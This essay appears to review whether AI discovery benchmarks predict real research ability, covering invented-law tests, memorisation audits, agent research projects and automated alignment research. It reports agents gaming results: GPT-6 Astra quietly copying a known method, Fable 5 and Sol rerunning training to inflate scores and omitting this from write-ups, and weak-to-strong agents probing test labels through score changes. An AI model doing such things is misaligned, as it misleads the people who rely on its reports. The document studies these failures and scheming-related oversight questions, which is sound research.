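GPT-6 was clearly better than GPT-5.5 at recovering hidden laws, scoring 14 points higher, but there was no clear difference between them on real data. For prediction, GPT-6 averaged 51 and GPT-5.5 averaged 50, where 50 means matching the best published formula. Real data may leave less room to improve, because noise limits how well any formula can predict and specialists developed the published ones.

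As in DiscoverPhysics, accurate prediction was a poor guide to whether a formula made sense. Huang and colleagues checked the models' formulas for the real data against requirements from the scientific literature, such as staying positive or levelling off at high values. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in accuracy, the more accurate one met more of the requirements only slightly more often than chance (53.6%, counting ties as half). In one nuclear physics problem, Qwen3.7-Max's formula was the most accurate of any model's, but it had a second peak that isn't in the data.

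### What the models already remembered

When a formula has been changed, a model can't recall the complete answer, but it may still remember the original. To test how much of the original the models knew, Huang and colleagues gave them only a description of the quantity to predict and the input variables, with units and typical ranges but no data. Each model made five attempts to write the standard formula. If at least three had the same structure as the best published formula, the researchers counted that formula as recalled.

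Of the 118 problems, 46 had formulas that none of the 14 models recalled, and 11 had formulas that all of them recalled. Opus 5.5 recalled the most (44%), and GPT-6 recalled 34%. For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-6 the same test on an older benchmark of textbook physics equations, and it recalled 76%. The SciLaws-Bench formulas are much less familiar, but models that can recall a third of them still have a considerable head start.

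Memory helped with the published part of the hidden laws but not noticeably with the rest. On the 11 problems that every model remembered, models recovered the published formula in 92% of attempts, compared with 61% on the 46 that none remembered. They found the complete law about equally often in both groups. GPT-6 found it in 39% of the unremembered problems, close to its 42% overall, so its success doesn't seem to depend on reciting the published formula beforehand.

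The equal shares also mean that models that reached the published formula were more likely to find the remaining terms when the formula was unfamiliar, about one time in five compared with one in seven for famous formulas. Models may stop too early when they recognise a famous formula. Every model recovered the Beer–Lambert law of light absorption, for example, but none found the complete hidden law. There were only 11 famous problems, though, and their new terms may happen to have been harder to detect.

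A formula may have been in the training data even if no model can recite it. All 118 formulas come from published papers, and the audit gave the models less information than the actual problems did. A model that can't recall a formula from a list of variables might still recognise it after seeing the curve it produces, as a person might. The audit is therefore good evidence that a model is familiar with the formulas it recalls, but weaker evidence that it is unfamiliar with the rest.

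### Better laws than the ones submitted

On the real-data problems, models sometimes try a good formula and then submit a worse one. Huang and colleagues reran the code from 66 problems and scored every candidate formula that a model had fitted. GPT-5.4-mini's best candidate scored an average of 14 points higher for prediction than the formula it submitted. For GPT-6 and Opus 5.5, the difference was only 3 to 4 points. The weaker models often had candidates about as good as those of the leading models, so much of their disadvantage came from how they chose the final answer.

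Some gap is unavoidable because the researchers picked the best candidate using test data that the model never saw. With many candidates, one will probably do well on that data by luck, and even an ideal scientist working from the model's evidence would sometimes submit a different formula. Such luck may explain most of a gap of 3 or 4 points, but it is a less convincing explanation for a gap of 14.

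A further experiment makes poor judgement a more likely explanation for GPT-5.4-mini's results. The model solved each problem 20 times and then chose among its own answers, five at a time. In 60% of its choices, another of the five answers was at least as good on both accuracy and scientific requirements, and better on one of them. With 20 answers to choose from instead of five, a perfect selector would have gained about 5 points on either measure, but the model gained less than 2.

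Opus 4.7's pass rate in DiscoverPhysics nearly doubled with five attempts, but only because the researchers could identify a successful one. A model that had to choose among its own attempts, and chose as badly as GPT-5.4-mini, would lose much of that gain.

### What "out-of-distribution" can mean

All of these worlds are out-of-distribution in that no text states their laws, but the researchers made them from mathematics that the training data covers at length. In the simplest DiscoverPhysics world, Opus 4.7 identified the force as the standard two-dimensional version of gravity, a textbook result. Wiemann and colleagues call their worlds "curated rather than genuinely novel".

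In SciLaws-Bench, AI agents proposed the new terms, and the judge favoured those that seemed plausible. The models that then searched for these terms were probably trained on much the same text, so they may find the same terms plausible. A term that no language model would propose is unlikely to be in the test. Similarly, human designers can't build a world around an idea that hasn't occurred to them.

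The instructions also give away some things that a scientist would have to find out. Agents in DiscoverPhysics are told that there is a law to find and that it may differ from real physics. In SciLaws-Bench, the model is told which variables are available and that the answer is a formula. A real researcher with an odd result may not know whether it has a simple explanation, or any explanation worth finding. Benchmark designers could test how models handle this uncertainty by including some worlds with no law, or with ordinary physics, and checking whether the models report that there is nothing new.

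Models can also fail to apply ideas that their training data describes. The training data for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 surely covers dark matter, which astronomers proposed because visible matter could not account for the motions they observed. Yet neither model considered hidden masses when visible particles could not account for the motion in a test world. A model may therefore score low in an unusual world because it fails to apply what it knows, not because it lacks knowledge about something new.

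The answers in these experiments are new, and so are many of the combinations of ideas. None of the worlds seems to require a concept missing from human writing, but most human discoveries don't either. Open research problems come closer to testing for new concepts because nobody knows in advance what the answer will need. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) notes that language models have already made discoveries in many fields.

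### Puzzle games and historical cutoffs

Interactive puzzle games such as ARC-AGI-3 and DiG-bench give the player less guidance about what to look for. Recent models do well at both with the Schema scaffold, but the games they played are public, so later models may have seen them in training. The player can also assume that every game has a solution, which is useful to know after many failures.

Researchers can keep test games out of the training data by making new ones. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a language model invent games and write the programs that run them, so researchers can produce as many as they need. As with the terms in SciLaws-Bench, though, these games may resemble games in the model's training data.

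Another approach would be to train a model only on text from before a known discovery and see whether it can make the discovery itself. The answer would then be real science instead of something a benchmark designer made up. For example, a model trained only on text from before 1915 could try to explain why Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, which Einstein did that year with general relativity.

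Such a test would be hard to run fairly. Later editions and introductions can add modern knowledge to old books, and a single leaked passage could give away the answer. There is also much less text from before 1915 than from today, so the model would probably be weaker in general and might fail for reasons that have little to do with discovery. The choice of question would also help the model, because Mercury's orbit was one of many unexplained observations in 1914, and asking about it would tell the model which anomaly matters.

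## Whether test scores predict real research

Testing a model on invented laws keeps it from recalling the answer, but finding those laws is still a much smaller job than research. Scores on discovery tasks are useful for choosing a researcher, human or machine, only if high scorers also tend to do better research. Psychologists looked for this link in people long before anyone tested a language model.

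Mahoney and DeMonbreun (1977), in *Psychology of the scientist*, compared scientists with Protestant ministers on a version of the 2-4-6 task, and the scientists did no better. If the task measured what makes someone good at science, they should have done better. Perhaps being good at science depends mostly on things the task leaves out, such as knowing a field, getting equipment to work and having colleagues who object. Or scientists may test ideas carefully at work but not bother to with a puzzle. Cosmos' *Even scientists jump to conclusions and that's a problem* describes a later study of scientists' cognitive biases, whose author conceded that it didn't establish that the same biases affect how scientists plan and evaluate their own projects.

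A model's score is therefore weak evidence of whether it can do research, since working scientists don't stand out on the task. But comparing scientists with ministers doesn't show whether scientists who test hypotheses better also do better research. The task may also be more informative about models than about people, because a scientist with bad testing habits has referees and rivals to catch the mistakes, while an agent working alone may have nobody.

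### What can distort a score

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Many AI benchmarks have more basic faults. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, recently reviewed eight benchmarks. It verified one, judged three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

A test score can overstate a model's research ability if the model already knows the answer. In another Epoch AI project, agents tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one called SDPO, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, but its training data probably included the SDPO paper. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that it searched the starting code for "SDPO" and built its method on a partial copy of SDPO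 without mentioning this. They attribute most of its score to memory. Evidence that a model relied on memory is rarely this clear in games with hidden rules.

A model can also practise on similar tests without seeing the answers. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this to teaching a student to the SAT. In a small-scale example, Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on number games. The model then found many more rules, but its results on hard mathematics problems hardly changed. Someone who saw only the game scores might think it had become a much better investigator in general.

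Weak prompting has the opposite effect and makes a model look worse than it is. Telling Qwen3-32B to "think in opposites" raised its success nearly as much as that training did, so its original score understated what it could do. Trying to get a model's best performance is called elicitation. Researchers can reduce the problem by trying several prompts and scaffolds, but a prompt that explains how to test a hypothesis also does part of the task for the model.

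The score may depend on a language model's judgment. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two AI reviewers graded papers by an autonomous research system. They could search the web but did not see the system's code, data or records. Without these, a reviewer can't tell whether the experiments took place. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, warns that a paper can seem sound even if nobody ran its experiments as described. Hidden-rule games don't need an AI judge when a program can compare the player's rule with the true one.

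### How much 100 games can show

The remaining threat is a test with too few distinct problems. GPT-5.2-Chat found the hidden rule in 75 of 100 word games. If the games were independent, the standard error of that score would be √(0.75 × 0.25 / 100), or 4.3 percentage points. The 95% interval would extend 1.96 standard errors, or about 8.5 points, either way, so a model that scored 70% might easily be just as good.

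Games that share a hidden rule aren't independent, because a model that has trouble with the rule once will probably have trouble with it again. If each rule appears in *m* games, and the results of games with the same rule have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* games are worth only about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent ones. Jhaveri and colleagues' 80 games used 16 rules, or 5 games per rule. The table shows what this does to a score of 75%.

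| Correlation between games with the same rule | Equivalent independent games | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no connection) | 80 | ± 9 points |
| 0.2 | 44 | ± 13 points |
| 0.5 | 27 | ± 16 points |
| 1 (all solved or all failed) | 16 | ± 21 points |

The word games had only five hidden categories. With 20 games in each category and a correlation of 0.2 between results in the same category, 100 games provide about as much information as 21 independent games, and the margin of error on GPT-5.2-Chat's 75% score grows from ±8.5 percentage points to nearly ±19. The true correlation could be higher, since some categories were easier for this model than others.

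These wider intervals apply to claims about rules in general. Comparing two models on the same games is more precise, because a hard rule lowers both scores. But predicting research performance requires generalizing to problems outside the test, so adding new rules helps far more than replaying old ones.

### Conjectures that AI has settled

In 2026, AI settled several famous mathematical questions. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

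By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture says that if a map built from polynomials has a Jacobian determinant that is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo it. A mathematician can check a counterexample by calculating the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place, which means that nothing can undo it. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that this check is extremely quick, but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find the example.

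In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a proof, made with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread out. *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker* (Linford, 2026) reports that a prose draft ran past 250,000 pages, far too long for a referee to read. But the proof was also written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Teams led by Andrew Sutherland at MIT and Michael Rubinstein at Waterloo separately rebuilt a condensed version of 76,000 lines on isolated computers and confirmed the proof, according to seldon.report's *28 November 2026* (2026).

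People seem to have supplied little of the mathematics. *Q* quotes an account of Anthropic's Riemann result in which a staff member who isn't a mathematician told Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model.

### Research projects that agents failed

Agents have done much worse at open-ended AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike what it has processed before. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate credits for experiments.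 Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission, giving one agent's paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' early hypotheses were also reasonable and resembled the original authors' first ideas.

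The agents then dropped most of those ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal was useful. One grader called this conclusion "a huge leap". AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human graders, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

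The agents gave up hypotheses they had barely tested, whereas Wason's students kept hypotheses they should have doubted. In a number game, one contradictory answer is enough to reject a rule, but a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. Suppose an agent has three ideas that would all work, tests each with an experiment that misses a real effect 70% of the time, and drops an idea after one failure. It will drop all three about a third of the time. With experiments that miss only 20% of real effects, it would do so less than 1% of the time. A test that rewards quick falsification won't detect this weakness and might favour models that have it.

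Two papers are a very small sample. The collaborators' median forecast was that the agents had a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance. If that was the true chance for each paper, both would fail 49% of the time. The detailed records are better evidence than the two grades, and a rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold reproduced nearly all the failures. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) also acknowledges that team members' known position in the debate about AI progress could have influenced the study.

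Epoch AI's SDPO project asked agents to improve a number rather than write a paper. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had not seen the SDPO paper, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training technique that would beat a strong baseline. By a generous count, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the method's slower training and excluding changes the task didn't allow. Fable 5's technique didn't help.

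Both agents nevertheless reported improvements. They had repeated nearly identical training runs and counted the best results. If luck typically moves a result by one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will beat its average by about 1.5 points. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Kirgis and colleagues found nothing like this in their records, where the agents dropped their more marketable claims and reported negative results instead. That may be because a paper has no single number to inflate.

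The agents had trouble implementing good ideas as well as coming up with them. Fable 5.1, which probably had the SDPO paper in its training data, tried to implement the method but gave up after several negative experiments. Even when the researchers gave Fable 5 the paper's full text, it didn't match the original result.

### Everyday work at a research group

Epoch AI has also tested whether models can do its staff's work, such as planning research projects, running pilot experiments and designing graphics. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%, but Hong and colleagues point out that Epoch would have rejected or sent back any of this work if an employee had submitted it.

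In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was evaluating too few tokens, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented this as a key finding about the models' abilities. Yet Astra does extremely well on discovery tasks. It controlled variables without prompting and solved all 15 tasks in Causal Discovery Bench, and OpenAI reports that it scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar grid puzzles (*GPT-6 Astra*). The environments in those tasks work as designed, whereas in the pilot Astra had to notice that its own set-up had produced the result. When something surprised Dunbar's biologists, they suspected their set-up first.

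The November round is more direct evidence that test scores can fail to predict useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Part of that gap may be chance, because there were so few tasks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings.

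### Whether easy checking explains the difference

AI may have succeeded in mathematics because a model can be wrong on nearly every attempt and still succeed if checking is easy and certain. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is right. With 5,000 independent attempts and a perfect check, the chance of finding at least one right answer is over 99%. But if the check also passes 5% of wrong answers, about 250 wrong answers will pass along with about five right ones, so only 2% of the answers that pass will be correct. Someone then has to sort them by other means, such as careful experiments, which the agents were weak at.

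Other results fit this explanation. Kirgis and colleagues' survey of earlier work lists several projects in which agents beat a human baseline, and in all of them a program could score each attempt. The company Prime Intellect ran agents on one such task, training a small language model in as few steps as possible. The best models did much better than the rest, but no run produced a fundamentally new method.

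The SDPO project fits the explanation, even though its agents had a score to improve and mostly failed. The explanation predicts such failures when checks are expensive and uncertain. Each check in the project required an expensive training run and gave a noisy result, which let the agents mistake luck for progress, or present it as progress.

Still, easy checking can't explain everything, because a checker is no help unless someone proposes the right candidate. Tao's remark about brute force implies that Fable searched for counterexamples far better than chance. Easy checking also lets companies train models on huge numbers of problems that a computer marks automatically, so the models may have become better at mathematical reasoning, including at recognising when an idea has failed. If so, they aren't making up for poor hypothesis testing, at least in mathematics.

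The comparison between fields is a poor way to decide between these explanations because the projects used different models and amounts of computing power, and solved conjectures get attention while failed attempts usually don't. A better experiment would give one model the same mathematical problems with a checker that is available after every attempt, available only at the end, or occasionally wrong. Success should fall steeply as the checker becomes less available or less reliable if checking makes up for poor testing, but much less if the model has learned to test its own ideas.

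### A test built from real projects

One way to make scores more relevant is to base the test questions on research projects. For *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) had experts in biology, chemistry, materials and physics choose projects that interested them and divide these into 43 recurring kinds of problem, such as working out a molecule's structure from its spectrum. They then wrote or collected 1,125 questions about these problems. For eight projects, models also worked in a loop, proposing candidates, receiving results from a simulator or other program, and then proposing better candidates.

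The models did worse on these questions than on general science tests. GPT-5 scored 86% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but the best scores on these questions ranged from 60% in chemistry and physics to 75% in materials. These averages also combine very different results on individual tasks. GPT-5 scored 85% on planning how to synthesise a molecule but only 23% on working out structures from one kind of spectrum.

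Since the questions and projects covered the same topics, the researchers could see whether one predicted the other.

| Topic | Questions | Project |
|---|---|---|
| Finding equations from data | strong | beat PySR, a standard program for the job |
| Planning a chemical synthesis | strong | did not beat traditional software |
| Properties of metal complexes | weak | found the best of 1.37 million candidates within 100 proposals |
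| Physics of interacting particles | weak | most models did not beat a simple evolutionary algorithm |

High and low test scores each occurred with both good and poor project results. In the synthesis project, models that knew individual reactions well often proposed invalid molecules or steps when they had to plan a whole route, and the older GPT-4o did best. With the metal complexes, models that often couldn't predict a compound's properties could still identify a good direction to search. Picking 100 candidates at random would have included the best one less than once in 10,000 tries.

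All eight projects had automatic scoring, which is further evidence that an easy check doesn't guarantee success. Automatic scoring can't make a model propose valid steps, for example.

Song and colleagues conclude that question scores only partly predict project results. The cases where scores failed to predict results are less certain than the table suggests, because some topics had very few questions. Ten questions covered the properties of metal complexes, and a score near 50% on ten questions has an interval of about 30 points either way. The project results also come from only a few models and a single search strategy. The questions had fixed answers and didn't let the model run tests, so their poor match with project results doesn't show that a discovery task would predict those results equally badly. The models date from 2024 and 2025, but higher scores from newer models wouldn't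 by themselves show what predicts research.

### Whether the process matters if the result is right

Some of this evidence suggests that people should judge AI research by its results alone. A proof in Lean is correct however Claude found it, and nobody rejects a new material because a model reached it by lucky guesses. Scientists test hypotheses no better than ministers do on the 2-4-6 task, yet science works. On this view, a model that ignores evidence along the way is inefficient, but it mostly just wastes computing time.

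Ríos-García and colleagues take the opposite view and judge agents by how they reason as well as by whether they finish the task. The best argument for this is that most results can't be verified with a proof checker. Readers of an ordinary paper rely on the researchers having run the experiments properly, looked for errors and reported what went wrong. Fable 5's reruns show how a result can look like success when the process was bad, and Owen and Bye found the problem only by checking the work. The process also helps predict later performance, because a model that reached one right answer by luck will probably not repeat it, and a single result doesn't show whether the model was lucky.

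Peer review is a weak substitute for examining how the research was done. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same papers. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Reviewers also see only the finished papers, so a developer can submit many and publicise the one that is accepted.

People who judge agents by outcomes can fairly object that a tidy process may not produce anything worthwhile. Kirgis and colleagues' agents kept logs, honestly reported negative results and supplied code to reproduce them, but both papers still failed. An agent could also learn to write down rival hypotheses and then ignore them. Any measure of good process therefore needs evidence that it correlates with good results, at least on problems where someone can check the results.

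Examining how an agent reached a result matters most when the result is hardest to check. It matters little for a Lean proof, which a computer can verify, but if a claim would take months to replicate, the record of the agent's process may be most of the available evidence.

### The study that would settle it

To test whether discovery tasks predict research performance, researchers would have to score the same models on both. They would first give each model a large set of new discovery tasks, with many distinct rules and several prompts, and publish predictions of how well each model would do at research. Later, the models would work on research questions that were still unpublished, as in Kirgis and colleagues' study, and experts would grade the resulting papers without knowing which model wrote each one.

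We can test the value of discovery scores by adding them to a general benchmark index and checking whether they improve predictions of research grades. A correlation between discovery scores and research grades would not be enough, because newer models are better at nearly everything, so both would rise together even if one had nothing to do with the other. The gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on staff work suggests that the general index leaves some differences unexplained.

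The grades would also need to be reliable. In the NeurIPS experiments, about half of the variation in review scores was subjective. Even a perfect predictor would correlate with such noisy grades at only about 0.71, the square root of one half. Averaging four independent sets of grades would raise this maximum to about 0.89.

Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 four times out of five takes about 29 models, and a correlation of 0.3 takes about 85. Models from the same family add less information because they tend to share strengths and weaknesses. With 30 models, ten research questions and the $3,000 that Kirgis and colleagues allowed for each run, the model use alone would cost $900,000. Experts would also have to grade 300 papers, and the original study by Kirgis and colleagues covered only two because each took days to review. By the time the grading was finished, many of the models would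 be out of date. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

A smaller study could use fewer models and score each operation separately. Suppose a model repeatedly drops hypotheses after weak tests in a noisy discovery task. Graders could look for the same fault in its research records, where a single project offers dozens of chances to observe it. The study should include some projects whose results are easy to check with certainty and some whose results are not. If easy checking makes up for poor testing, discovery scores should predict success mainly in the projects without an easy, certain check.

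## What the tests could say about automating AI safety research

Most plans to automate AI safety research concern alignment, the part that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Agents already do well on alignment projects that have a score to improve, which makes each attempt easy to check. Discovery tests would matter more for projects without such a score, where people have to judge a conclusion partly by how the agent reached it.

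### Research with a score to improve

One alignment problem is how to train AI systems that are more capable than the people training them. Researchers study a small version in which a weak model labels the training examples, sometimes wrongly, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The strong model would usually do better if it learned from correct labels, and a method's score is the share of the gap between the weak model's accuracy and that higher accuracy that it recovers. If those accuracies are 60% and 80%, a method that gets the strong model to 70% without correct labels scores 0.5.

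Anthropic gave this problem to agents to find out whether language models can help align themselves, as *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best scored 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed and tested their own methods, shared what they learned, and reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

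The agents had some advantages. They worked for a combined 800 hours and could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly choosing methods that happened to suit the test data. Some also cheated. An agent could learn the correct label for a test question by changing its answer and seeing whether the score rose. On mathematics questions, an agent noticed that the most common answer was often right, which let it ignore the weak model. None of the researchers had foreseen these tricks.

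Results on new data are therefore better evidence than the 0.97. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming data. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on programming, because it relied on the strong model's initial guesses, which were much worse there. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which could easily be noise. They suspect the initial judgements they got from the model weren't good enough, since they tried only one way of asking for them.

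These agents seem to have tested ideas more sensibly than those in Kirgis and colleagues' study, which dropped ideas after weak experiments. Wen and colleagues noticed during development that agents without a prescribed workflow first ran a quick experiment to check an idea's premise. If a method failed, an agent could read the training logs, find a technical fault, fix it and try again. These are informal observations, but the score may explain the difference, because an agent that can measure another attempt within hours has less reason to give up after one failure.

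### Ten failures and 28 researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document. For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced it in a small open-weight model. Each attempt could use about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

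The agents tried to improve results on three to five benchmarks at once. A method's score was the geometric mean, across the benchmarks, of the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that it closed. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53%. The agents therefore couldn't score well by fixing the behaviour only in the easiest setting.

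For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also tested the methods with Petri, a tool in which one language model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour and another grades the response. The methods helped in almost every comparison. The improvement didn't carry over when the agents worked on a single benchmark instead of several.

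The methods probably made the models worse at following precise instructions. Scores on this skill fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's other abilities, but their check could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

To compare the agents with humans, the researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written about at least one of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours to develop a method. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

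This doesn't show that the agents had better ideas, because the people submitted a method without running or improving it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and noise typically moved a score by 2 points, the top scorer would look about 5 points better than it was. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on other abilities. Anyone who had run one of these methods even once would have seen the problem and might have fixed it. Chen and colleagues make the same point and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

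A further experiment tested the human ideas more fairly. The researchers started 30 new runs from the human ideas, let another 30 choose their own direction, and gave both groups the same opportunity to improve their methods. The two groups did about equally well. The agents could abandon the human idea after trying it, so the experiment is weak evidence of how good the ideas were. But it suggests that a good first hypothesis matters less when an agent can test many hypotheses against a score.

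In the earlier study, though, agents given different, loosely described starting directions improved faster and finished with better results than agents left to themselves, which soon converged on a few approaches. The August agents also converged, but with no obvious harm to their results. Perhaps the published literature already contained good methods for well-known failures, so the agents had less need to look elsewhere.

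Cheating was less common in August, or at least less often detected. Monitors found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and 26 of those involved rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score. The monitors were language models, including the model that ran the agents, so they may have missed some cases.

The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 had been improving its data against that audit, so the 65% may be somewhat inflated, but it is still an impressive result for about 2,400 training examples.

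### Research that is hard to check

A low score on a deception benchmark is useful only if the benchmark measures deception that matters. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith argues that how hard it is to automate research depends largely on how well people can evaluate it. If they can tell good work from bad, they can train a system on those judgements or keep adjusting the system until its work is good.

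Some research, like the Anthropic projects, aims to improve a numerical measure. Much of the rest resembles ordinary science, in which researchers have to interpret experiments but can test their interpretations with further experiments. Carlsmith puts most experimental alignment research in this second group and is fairly optimistic about it, because people have a good record of evaluating such work. Conceptual research is the most difficult case, because people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it. An overall argument that a new AI system is safe is partly conceptual. Philosophy and forecasting the distant future have the same problem, and experts in those fields often disagree for a very long time.

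Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to find better ways of evaluating the conceptual work. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reach those results. A method of supervision that works there might also help people supervise research they don't fully understand.

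Evaluators can also look at the process that produced a piece of research. If a system trained on easy physics problems also does well on harder ones that people can still mark, evaluators have some reason to trust it on problems slightly too hard for people to mark. Discovery tests provide this kind of evidence by showing how an agent investigates a problem whose answer is known, which may indicate how it would investigate an open one.

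In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute are more worried about the experimental work. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to establish whether the next is safe. They argue that even assuming the agents are not scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of their own), they could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong.

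The argument starts from tasks that lack a clear standard of success and that people misjudge in systematic ways. One is deciding what an experiment on a small or specially trained model implies about a much more capable one. Another is combining many results into a single estimate of risk, which requires knowing how much the results depend on one another.

Suppose that before seeing any research, people think a new model is as likely to be scheming as not. Ten papers then report results that are each twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰ to 1, or about 1,000 to 1. If all ten rely on the same doubtful assumption, they might provide only as much evidence as one paper. The odds would then be only 2 to 1, leaving a 33% chance that the model is scheming. People who treated the papers as independent would be far too confident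 that it isn't, even if every result were accurate.

People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI system's mistakes to be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Copies of one model are likely to miss the same errors, so they may not correct one another as rival laboratories do. An agent may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under study that it is being tested.

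Science usually recovers from such errors, because later experiments expose them. For example, physicists eventually stopped believing in the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light waves. Bowkis and colleagues point out that safety researchers may not correct their errors in time, since people could deploy a dangerous system before discovering that its assessment was wrong.

### How much of the work can have a score

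Jan Leike, who worked on the weak-to-strong study, is more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike argues that researchers can already measure progress in several areas, and could write and refine detailed grading criteria for others. Agents that are poor at telling which ideas are promising could try many, filter the results and replicate the most interesting ones. People would also be able to follow the work, because the aim is a roughly human-level automated researcher in a field that alignment researchers know well.

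Replication helps rule out lucky results, but if ten copies of an agent all misread what a benchmark measures, they will all get the same misleading result. A reader replied below the essay that even well-defined tasks involve judgement. An agent that writes analysis code also decides what to plot and which odd results to mention, and reviewers can't recheck every one of these decisions.

Chen and colleagues give a narrower answer to Bowkis and colleagues. They use a benchmark to judge whether a method works, so flawed human judgement can't lead them to accept a bad one. That is a good answer for the ten failures they studied, but people still had to choose and validate the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

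Reviewers could also protect themselves by giving less weight to research from agents. Agents' mistakes would then mostly slow progress, because a thousand of their papers might change people's minds only as much as a few good ones. Deciding how much weight to give this research is difficult, but discovery tests could help by estimating how often an agent makes each kind of error and how often different agents make the same one.

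Bowkis and colleagues propose giving an agent the notes, code and meeting records from the first part of a completed research project, then comparing its next steps with what people did. They also propose asking agents to predict groups of related events, to see whether the agents recognise when several pieces of evidence are really one.

### An auditor with too narrow a suspicion

Many of the earlier findings about hypothesis testing apply directly to an audit, in which a person or an agent tries to find out when a model misbehaves. Suppose an auditor sorts prompts into 100 kinds and believes the model deceives people on 10 of them, when it actually deceives them on those 10 and 30 more. The auditor's belief is too narrow, like "increasing by two" in Wason's task.

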